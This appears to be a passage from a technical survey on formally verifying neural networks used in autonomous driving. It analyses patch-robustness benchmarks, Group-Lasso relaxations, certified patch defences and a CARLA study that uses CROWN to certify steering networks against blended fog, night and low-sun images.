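A verifier can also merge neighbouring locations. A box of 6 by 6 free pixels contains four locations of a 5-by-5 patch, so 196 boxes cover all 784 locations on the sign classifier's image. The larger boxes give looser bounds, but when a proof fails on one, the verifier can go back to the four original boxes, which is branch and bound applied to the patch's location.

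Some of the queries specify properties that no detector can satisfy. A 40-pixel patch can completely hide a distant sign that is 30 pixels wide, which makes the sign impossible to recognise. A lane detector can hardly preserve the labels of pixels under the patch either. A sensible property would have to exclude locations where the patch hides too much, or require only that the lane lines stay in place outside the patch.

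### The CCTSDB-YOLO benchmark

Luo, Ma and Han (2023), in *Benchmarking Formal Verification for Autonomous Driving in the Wild*, proposed benchmarks for two driving tasks, object detection and semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image with what it shows). For detection, they introduced what they call a patch-level disturbance, meant to resemble real conditions more closely than small changes to every pixel. The detection benchmark, CCTSDB-YOLO, is named after a Chinese traffic sign detection dataset and the YOLO family of detectors. Its network combines convolutions and ReLUs with max-pooling and interpolation layers, which resize the internal feature maps.

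Each CCTSDB-YOLO query leaves only two input values free. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) does not explain them, because it describes only the benchmarks scored that year and CCTSDB-YOLO was not one of them. They are most likely the patch's horizontal and vertical position, since an arbitrary pattern would need more values (27 for a colour patch of just 3 by 3 pixels).

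α,β-CROWN was the only tool with results on the benchmark in 2023. It proved 11 properties and found counterexamples to the other 28. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 39 queries, with the same split between proofs and counterexamples.

With so few free inputs, a verifier can divide their ranges very finely, as it can for a camera angle. If the two values are whole-pixel positions, a program can run the detector at every position instead. Even for the 142,129 locations in the table, running the network once per location would be manageable, but computing a proof for each would take a lot of computation.

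The low dimension is also the benchmark's main weakness. A real attacker designs the pattern as well as choosing where to put it, and two numbers cannot describe both. The 11 proofs therefore provide little evidence of robustness to a carefully designed patch. The 28 counterexamples are more informative because they show that the detector fails on 72% of the queries even when the attacker controls only two numbers.

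### All locations in one convex set

Nakagawa and colleagues tried to avoid the separate queries. They divide the image into non-overlapping groups of neighbouring pixels and let the attacker change at most k groups. In each chosen group, the straight-line distance between the old and new pixel values may be at most ε. An exact formulation needs a binary variable for each group to indicate whether the attacker chooses it, so the solver must again search through the possible locations.

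Their relaxation drops those variables and limits the total change instead:

‖δ₁‖₂ + ‖δ₂‖₂ + … + ‖δₘ‖₂ ≤ kε

Here δ_g is the change to group g, and ‖δ_g‖₂ is its length. The attacker can now concentrate a total change of up to kε in one place or spread it over the image. Every permitted patch stays within this limit, so a proof for the larger set also covers the patches. The name Group-Lasso comes from a statistical method that uses the same sum.

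In the two-neuron network, with one pixel per group, k = 1 and ε = 1, the condition is |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1. This is a diamond whose corners are the four most extreme patches. On the diamond, z₁ still lies between 0.5 and 2.5, and z₂ between −1 and 1. CROWN's lower bound, 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 2.4, has its minimum of 0.9 at the corner (0, −1). One query gives the same answer as the two separate ones.

That calculation uses CROWN, but Nakagawa and colleagues used semidefinite programming. They first checked how much the budget loosens the bound, using digit images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels and networks with two hidden layers of 5 to 20 neurons. These networks classified at most 53% of the digits correctly. On 50 images, the budget raised the attacker's best possible score by an average of 0.34% compared with the exact choice of groups, while letting every group change at once raised it by 93%. On the largest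 network, the running time fell from 116 seconds to 0.08 seconds.

The main experiment used handwritten digits at their normal size of 28 by 28 pixels, with groups of four pixels and k = 1. The smaller network has two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and the larger has three of 100 each. For each of 100 images, the verifier had to rule out one chosen wrong class. The table shows the percentage of images verified.

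| Method | Small, ordinary training (ε = 0.02) | Small, trained against PGD (ε = 0.1) | Larger, ordinary training (ε = 0.02) | Larger, trained against PGD (ε = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-Lasso | 86 | 91 | 69 | 69 |
| Mixed integer program | 80 | 70 | 84 | 0 |
| CROWN | 79 | 47 | 84 | 4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 77 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's main result is in the second column, where Group-Lasso verified 91% and the earlier methods at most 70%. But the comparison does not seem to use the same perturbation set for every method. Nakagawa and colleagues describe the earlier methods as verifiers for ordinary norm balls, and their pictures show those methods spreading changes across the whole image. A mixed integer program is exact when it finishes, so no relaxation could verify a higher percentage on the same perturbation set. If it did finish on the small network, the 21-point gap comes from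 the larger set it had to cover, not from a weaker method.

In the third column, however, CROWN verified 84% of the images and Group-Lasso 69%, even though CROWN apparently had the harder task. Group-Lasso's semidefinite relaxation must therefore have been considerably looser on that network. Someone with a digit network to certify could run both methods and keep every valid proof.

The patches are also weak. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can change one pixel by about 25 brightness steps or all four by about 13 each. A patch of unlimited strength could change all four from black to white, which requires ε = 2. The grid is also fixed, so a square of 2 by 2 pixels can overlap four groups, and a proof with k = 1 does not cover that case. Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their partition may not match the shape of a physical patch.

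They also write that the computation needed to check locations one by one grows exponentially with the number of locations. For a single patch, however, it grows linearly, and the exponential growth comes from allowing more patches. For one small patch on a small image, the 784 separate queries may still be the better choice, since each leaves most of a convolutional network's early neurons fixed, while the single convex set must allow for a patch near every neuron at once.

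Driving images are far too large for this method. Its central matrix has a row and a column for every input value and every neuron. A colour image of 416 by 416 pixels has 519,168 values, so the inputs alone would need a matrix with about 270 billion entries. Nakagawa and colleagues tested only fully connected networks and leave larger images and modern architectures to later work.

### Networks designed to withstand patches

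A manufacturer can also add a defence against patches. Xu, Ju and Wagner put a second, much smaller network after LaneNet to classify each detected lane line as real or fake. Its input is a straightened strip of the image along the line, 128 by 40 pixels. In their tests it caught 98% of the fake lines from patch attacks, accepted at least 95% of the real ones, and added 10% to the running time.

Those figures come from particular attacks and are not guarantees against others. The straightening step blocks the gradients that PGD needs, so attackers who also targeted the checker had to fool LaneNet first and the checker afterwards. An attack that targets both at once might do better. The checker's accuracy also depends on the share of real lines it is allowed to reject. When that limit was 1%, it missed 7% to 10% of the fake lines from these two-stage patch attacks and half of those from the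 two-stage ℓ∞ attack.

Certified defences go further by using a network whose structure makes a proof possible. Nakagawa and colleagues mention several, including one by Ping-Yeh Chiang and others that verifies each patch location separately. BagCert avoids checking every location by dividing the image into regions. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi's method limits how much of the network's decision a patch can affect, and its proof needs only counting.

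In one version of Levine and Feizi's method, the network classifies many narrow strips of the image separately, and the class with the most votes wins. If a sign image is 32 pixels wide and a strip 4 pixels wide starts at each column, wrapping around at the edge, there are 32 votes. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 8 strips, so the attacker can change at most 8 votes. If "stop" gets 26 votes and "give way" gets 6, the worst the attacker can do is make the result 18 to 14, and "stop" still wins. The proof covers every patch pattern and location, regardless of the network's depth.

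This check is fast enough to consider running in the car on every frame. It also works if the camera image already contains a patch. The clean image differs from the recorded one only under that patch, so a lead of more than 16 votes proves that the answer would have been the same without the patch.

But the manufacturer has to replace its network to get this guarantee, whereas α,β-CROWN can be run on the network already in the car. The new network may also be less accurate, since a strip 4 pixels wide shows little of a sign. The guarantee weakens quickly as the patch grows. A patch 10 pixels wide touches 13 of the 32 strips, so the winning class would need at least 30 votes.

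## Steering networks in fog, night and low sun

NVIDIA's PilotNet, which learned to steer from recordings of people driving, made steering networks popular in 2016. These networks turn a camera image into a steering angle without listing the lane lines or other cars along the way. Engineers therefore can't check lane or car detection separately, and a proof has to cover the whole network, from the pixels to the steering angle.

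The steering network has a single output, the steering angle, so a verifier only has to compute a lower and an upper bound on it. Stating the property to verify is harder, because it requires describing "the same road in fog" as a perturbation set and working out how far the angle can change before the car leaves its lane.

### Earlier work

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried to prove statements such as "when the road bends right, the network never steers far left" about an Audi network that computes the next point the car should drive to. They trained a small classifier to recognise right bends from neurons near the network's output, because nobody can write "the road bends right" as conditions on pixels. A solver then searched for values of those neurons that the classifier labels a right bend and that make the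 remaining layers steer far left. The solver only had to analyse the last few layers, however large the network was.

If the neurons could take any value, the solver would find counterexamples that no road image produces. Cheng and colleagues therefore limited the neurons to the values they took on training images from a stretch of German motorway, and required a monitor in the car to warn when a value falls outside these limits. For values within the limits, they proved that the network never steers far left in a right bend, but could not prove that it never steers straight on. The proof offers little protection against an attacker, because the classifier that identifies bends uses the same neurons as the steering layers. An altered image of a right bend can give those neurons values typical of a left bend, causing errors in both the classification and the steering, and the proof does not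 cover this case.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, proposed to bound the error in a network's estimate of a machine's state, then compute every state the machine could reach with errors up to that size. They tested the two steps on separate examples, neither of them a car. For a network that tells odd digits from even ones, pixel errors of up to 0.01 gave bounds of about ±0.1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other example was an electric motor whose speed and current had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. They could prove one controller safe with estimation errors of up to 0.05, but not 0.1. The two scales are unrelated, but 0.1 is about a tenth of the range in both examples, so bounds as loose as the digit network's would have been too loose to prove this controller safe.

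In *Verifying robustness of neural networks in vision-based end-to-end autonomous driving*, Bernardeschi, Lami and colleagues (2025) tested driving networks against image changes too small to see and obtained probabilistic guarantees. Such a guarantee limits how often failures occur when the inputs follow some distribution. An attacker can search for inputs that cause failures, so even a rare failure may be enough for an attack.

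### Four networks on two simulated roads

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Menuka Ghalan, Charles Rodgers and Zachary Asher of Western Michigan University ran CROWN on complete steering networks and compared its results with laps driven in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The car drove a highway loop in both directions and a 1.42-mile lap of a city arterial with tighter corners. A separate program kept the car at 20 mph and drove it through the arterial's two intersections, which the analysis excludes.

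For each road, they trained one network on clear weather only and one on clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs and take colour images of 84 by 28 pixels. The arterial networks needed larger images to keep the car in its lane, and have 50,944 and 101,888 ReLUs. All four have five layers and learned to imitate a larger network that nobody tried to verify. They were kept shallow because Ghalan and colleagues found that deeper networks with the same number of neurons had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide.

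The perturbation set depends on a single number, as in the earlier proofs about brightness and rotation. At regular points along the road, which they call poses, the simulator rendered the view once in clear weather and once in, say, fog. The set contains every blend of the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_fog − x_clear), for s from 0 to 1

The strength s is 0 for the clear image and 1 for full fog. Both images must come from exactly the same camera position, so the study needed a simulator. Paired photographs from a real dataset came from separate drives and also differed in viewpoint. A standard fog formula matched the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the rendered fog. Rain didn't work either, because CARLA places it at random.

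Blending a clear image with a foggy one leaves the distance more visible than thinner fog would. Suppose full fog lets through 90% of the light from the road just ahead and 10% of the light from the road far away. Fog half as dense would let through 95% and 32%, but an equal blend of the clear and foggy images keeps 95% and 55%. Low sun has a similar problem, because real shadows move as the sun sinks, while a blend fades them in at fixed positions. The proofs cover the blends, and checking how closely these match intermediate weather would require rendering that weather.

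### From lane width to a steering tolerance

The lane is 3.500 metres wide and the car, a Tesla Model 3, is 2.164 metres wide including its mirrors. A centred car therefore has (3.500 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres of room on each side.

To turn this distance into an angle, Ghalan and colleagues used a simple model of a car's motion. A car with speed v and distance L between its axles turns at a rate of about vδ/L when its wheels are at a small angle δ. If the steering is wrong by a constant Δδ, the heading is wrong by vtΔδ/L after t seconds, and the car drifts sideways at v times that. Adding up the drift over T seconds gives a sideways offset of

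y(T) = v² T² Δδ / (2L)

Setting y(T) to 0.668 metres, with v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, gives

Δδ = (2 × 3.005 × 0.668) / (8.94² × 1.85²) = 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees

The networks express steering as a fraction of the maximum angle, 70 degrees, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

Every number in this calculation except T comes from the car, the road or the chosen speed. T is how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues set T to 1.85 seconds based on the size of the steering error when the car began to leave its lane on the highway, then used the same value on the arterial.

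The tolerance shrinks with the square of the speed. With the same T, it would be 0.09 degrees at 60 mph, a ninth of the value at 20 mph. The highway verdicts therefore apply to a car travelling far below normal highway speed.

### Averaging along the road

At each pose, the verifier bounds the deviation, which is the steering on the blended image minus that on the clear image. Ghalan and colleagues first compared the largest single deviation with the tolerance, but this rejected networks that drove well, because a brief error hardly moves a car. Steering 3 degrees too far left for one control step of 0.2 seconds and 3 degrees too far right for the next shifts this car by about 6 centimetres. Holding a 3-degree error in one direction for 1.85 seconds would shift it by 2.4 metres.

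They therefore averaged the deviations over the whole lap, so that errors in opposite directions cancel. A network passes if no choice of strengths can push this average past the tolerance of 0.0120 in either direction.

Each pose may have its own strength, so even ten strengths at each of the arterial's 133 poses would give 10¹³³ combinations. Ghalan and colleagues use this number to show how much more a proof covers than a test drive. But the average is highest when each pose has its own worst strength, so running the network on 1,330 images would find the worst combination. CROWN also covers the infinitely many strengths between those ten.

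An average over a whole lap can also hide a dangerous stretch of road. Suppose the deviation is four times the tolerance at ten consecutive poses and zero at the other 123. The average is 0.30 of the tolerance, so the network passes. By the formula above, a car with that steering error would use up its 0.668 metres in less than a second. The poses are also about 14 metres apart, and the verifier doesn't check the images between them. A certificate in this study therefore proves that the average deviation at the chosen poses is within the tolerance, but it doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane.

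### Cutting the strength range instead of optimising slopes

CROWN's bounds loosen as the range of s grows, so Ghalan and colleagues cut the range into 16 pieces at every pose, ran CROWN on each, and kept the worst result. They also tried alpha-CROWN, which took far longer and barely improved the bounds. They give no figures for the comparison, but a small example shows how this can happen.

Suppose two neurons both switch on when the fog's strength passes 0.3. One steers left and the other steers right by the same amount, so the true deviation is always zero:

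ReLU(s − 0.3) − ReLU(s − 0.3) = 0

To compute a lower bound, a verifier uses the lower line for the first neuron and the upper line for the second. The table shows the resulting lower bounds on the deviation.

| Range of s | CROWN | Optimised slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole range, 0 to 1 | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| 16 equal pieces, worst result | −0.0125 | −0.0100 |

Optimising the slope over the whole range removes less than a third of the error, while cutting the range into 16 pieces removes about 96%. In 15 of the pieces, neither neuron switches on or off, so the bound is exact. Only the piece from 0.25 to 0.3125 contains the switch, and on such a short range both lines are close to the ReLU. Cutting also improves the upper line, which no choice of α can do. After the cut, optimising the slope can reduce the error by only another 0.0025.

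The 16 pieces don't depend on each other, so a graphics card can bound them at the same time, while an optimiser has to take its steps one after another.

Optimising α can help when there is only one parameter, but cutting that parameter's range into pieces usually gives the same improvement with less computation. When both inputs of the two-neuron network equalled one number s, optimising α raised the bound from 0.9 to 1.4. Ordinary CROWN also reaches 1.4 if the range of s is cut into eight equal pieces. Ghalan and colleagues explain the result by saying that alpha-CROWN's gains come from high-dimensional sets and from splitting neurons, neither of which a single strength offers. This isn't quite right in general, since optimising α improved the bound in the one-parameter example.

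Splitting the input range also tightens the pre-activation bounds in every layer, whereas splitting a neuron may not tighten the bounds in the layers before it, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes. In its experiments, input splitting was highly effective on small problems with few inputs. With several inputs, the program has to choose which range to split, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* notes that some choices tighten the bound far more than others. With a single strength as the input, only the number of pieces has to be chosen. That number matters, since one case in the CARLA study came out at 1.07 times the tolerance with only four pieces.

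When only one strength varies, approximation can be avoided altogether. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed how to compute a ReLU network's exact output along a straight line between two inputs. Their program follows the line through the network layer by layer and marks each point where a neuron switches on or off. The output is linear between neighbouring marks, so its highest and lowest values along the line occur at a mark or an endpoint.

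On the line from (−1, −1) to (1, −0.75) in the two-neuron network, the first neuron switches on at s = 2/9 and the second is never negative, so there is one mark. The output is 1.4 at both ends and 1.01 at the mark, a drop that testing only the ends would miss.

The number of marks can grow quickly with depth, but Sotoudeh and Thakur report that their program often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons. The program could probably have replaced CROWN for the highway networks and perhaps for the arterial ones. CROWN would still be better when two or more strengths vary, such as those of fog and low sun, because the exact method works only along a line.

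### The verdicts

Ghalan and colleagues ran three laps in a simulator for each combination of network and weather. A combination failed if the car left its lane at any point. The verifier then took a few minutes per combination on one graphics card, about as long as the laps. The table shows the largest distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the lane, with a limit of 0.67 metres.

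| Road | Trained on | Condition | Laps | Largest offset | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | stayed in lane | 0.40 m | certified |
| Highway | Clear only | Night | left lane | over limit | not certified |
| Highway | Clear only | Low sun | left lane | over limit | not certified |
| Highway | All four | Fog | stayed in lane | 0.11 m | certified |
| Highway | All four | Night | stayed in lane | 0.26 m | certified |
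| Highway | All four | Low sun | stayed in lane | 0.16 m | certified |
| Arterial | Clear only | Fog | left lane | over limit | not certified |
| Arterial | Clear only | Night | left lane | over limit | not certified |
| Arterial | Clear only | Low sun | left lane | over limit | not certified |
| Arterial | All four | Fog | stayed in lane | 0.59 m | not certified |
| Arterial | All four | Night | stayed in lane | 0.30 m | not certified |
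| Arterial | All four | Low sun | stayed in lane | 0.67 m | certified |

All four networks also stayed in their lane in clear weather. The verifier certified them there too, but trivially, because the deviation of a clear image from itself is always zero.

On the highway, the verifier's results match the laps in all six cases. This is encouraging, but Ghalan and colleagues chose both the averaging rule and the horizon T using this road. With one adjustable threshold, they could match the laps perfectly as long as the two failures had the two largest bounds. If the bounds were unrelated to driving, that would happen one time in 15.

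The arterial is a better test because they changed nothing before using the method there. The verifier's results matched the laps in four of six cases. Both mismatches were on the cautious side, since the verifier did not certify a network that had stayed in its lane.

On the arterial, the bound on the average was a poor guide to how close the car came to leaving its lane. The only informative certificate there went to the network trained on all four conditions, driving in low sun, although it strayed the full 0.67 metres from the centre, to the nearest hundredth of a foot. At night the same network never strayed more than 0.30 metres, but the verifier did not certify it.

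### Between the clear image and full fog

The arterial network trained only on clear weather deviates most somewhere between the two images, like the two-neuron network on the line above. In fog, its average deviation was 0.69 of the tolerance at full strength, so it would have passed a check at full fog alone, but the average reached 1.01 at s = 0.41. In low sun, the average was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at s = 0.60.

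Ghalan and colleagues connect these intermediate strengths with the laps, in which the car left its lane every time. However, the laps were run at full strength, where the average was well within the tolerance. A weakness at s = 0.41 can't explain why the car left its lane at s = 1. The verifier's failure to certify the network agrees with the laps, but apparently has a different cause.

The same seems to be true of the highway network trained on clear weather when it drove in low sun. Its average stayed within the tolerance at every fixed strength, including full strength, and the verifier rejected it only because the strength could vary along the road. So in three of the five cases where the car left its lane, the average at the strength actually driven was within the tolerance. One likely reason is that a large error on a short stretch of road had little effect on the average. Another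 is that once the car drifts, its camera captures different images from the ones the verifier checked.

The failures at intermediate blends may still be real, but nobody has tested them in a driving run yet. Ghalan and colleagues leave that to later work. The test would be simple, because the simulator could feed the network images blended at s = 0.41 for a whole lap.

The disagreements are easier to explain. For the arterial network trained on all four conditions, no single strength of fog or darkness pushed the average past the tolerance. When the strength could change from pose to pose, the average reached 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and 1.210 times at night. For example, if weak fog causes a deviation of 1.5 at the first of two poses and −0.5 at the second, and strong fog does the reverse, either strength alone gives an average of 0.5. Weak fog at the first pose and strong fog at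 the second give an average of 1.5.

For every pose, Ghalan and colleagues found actual strengths at which the network's steering exceeds the tolerance. No sound verifier could have certified the network, so these failures to certify it don't come from loose bounds. The laps tested a much smaller set of conditions because they kept the weather constant along the road.

Which set is right depends on the conditions. Fog can vary along a road because it comes in banks, but darkness doesn't come and go every 14 metres. A compromise would be to limit how much the strength may change between neighbouring poses. The bounds on the 16 pieces at each pose would be enough for this. A program would only have to search for the worst sequence of pieces in which neighbouring poses have similar strengths, which is quick.

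Other results also suggest that fog on the arterial is difficult. The larger network that trained the small ones used up to 77% of the available room there. Ghalan and colleagues trained another 16 networks on all four conditions and tested them over 83 laps under a stricter limit. No network passed, and every network that reached the fog laps failed there. The verifier's failure to certify in fog may therefore have been a useful warning about a network that had passed three laps with about 7 centimetres to spare.

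### The fitted horizon and the clear reference

The tolerance depends on T squared, so a small error in T matters when a result is close to the limit. Ghalan and colleagues report that every highway verdict stays the same over a range of T whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end. This range includes the 1.5 seconds that drivers typically need to react to a surprise. They make no such claim for the arterial. The table shows how three of the arterial results, as multiples of the tolerance, change with T.

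| Network and condition | T = 1.85 s | T = 1.8 s | T = 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only, fog at s = 0.41 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Clear only, low sun at s = 0.60 | 1.87 | 1.77 | 1.23 |
| All four, fog varying by pose | 1.18 | 1.12 | 0.78 |

The result at s = 0.41 no longer holds if T is 0.05 seconds shorter. The low-sun result is much less sensitive to T. With T at 1.5 seconds, the verifier might also certify in fog the network trained on all four conditions, depending on how loose its bounds are. There is no obvious reason for T to be the same on roads with different corners.

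The tests also measure deviation from the network's output on the clear image, not from the correct steering, so a network that returned the same angle for every image would pass them all. Ghalan and colleagues guard against this by first requiring each network to drive well in clear weather. But the tolerance still assumes that a car starts in the middle of its lane with 0.668 metres to spare. On the arterial, the network trained on all four conditions was up to 0.40 metres off centre in clear weather, which left 0.27 metres. A steering error that begins at that point would need to stay below about 0.0049, not 0.0120.

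All of this evidence comes from one simulator and one car, which made no attempt to avoid traffic and had its speed controlled by a program. Real fog also scatters light from headlights and wets the lens. The method needs matching images from identical camera positions, so using it on a real road would require a simulated copy of that road and some evidence that the network reacts the same way to both.

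### Weather is not an attacker

The certificates cover blended images, which lie on a straight line between two pictures. They no longer apply if an attacker changes pixels independently, because the resulting image leaves that line. For a highway network, the ℓ∞ ball has 84 × 28 × 3 = 7,056 dimensions, far too many for a proof that cuts the ranges into pieces. Optimised slopes and splits on neurons would matter for a proof over this ball, but Ghalan and colleagues did not attempt one.

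CROWN's formula for the ℓ∞ ball shows roughly how demanding this would be. With ε = 8/255, as in the DERAIL attack, a linear bound on the steering can move by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. To keep this below 0.0120, the sum over all 7,056 pixel values would have to stay below 0.38, an average absolute value of about 0.00005 per coefficient, even if the lines around the ReLUs added no error.

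Attacks on other steering networks suggest that the danger is real. In *Adversarial Driving* (2021), an attack that computed a new alteration for each image moved the steering output by 0.478 on average over 800 attacks. A single alteration used on every image moved it by 0.111, while random noise of the same strength moved it by 0.002. The single alteration is especially relevant to a test based on averages, because the steering errors would not cancel out if it pushed the car in the same direction on every image.

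Attackers can also interfere with the camera. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues attacked driving networks in CARLA with sound waves that blur the image, electromagnetic interference that distorts it, and digital alterations that add ghost objects. The method of Ghalan and colleagues might suit the blur, because a simulator can render sharp and blurred images from the same position and a verifier can cover the blends between them. The method would not suit ghost objects, because the attacker can choose their pixels freely.
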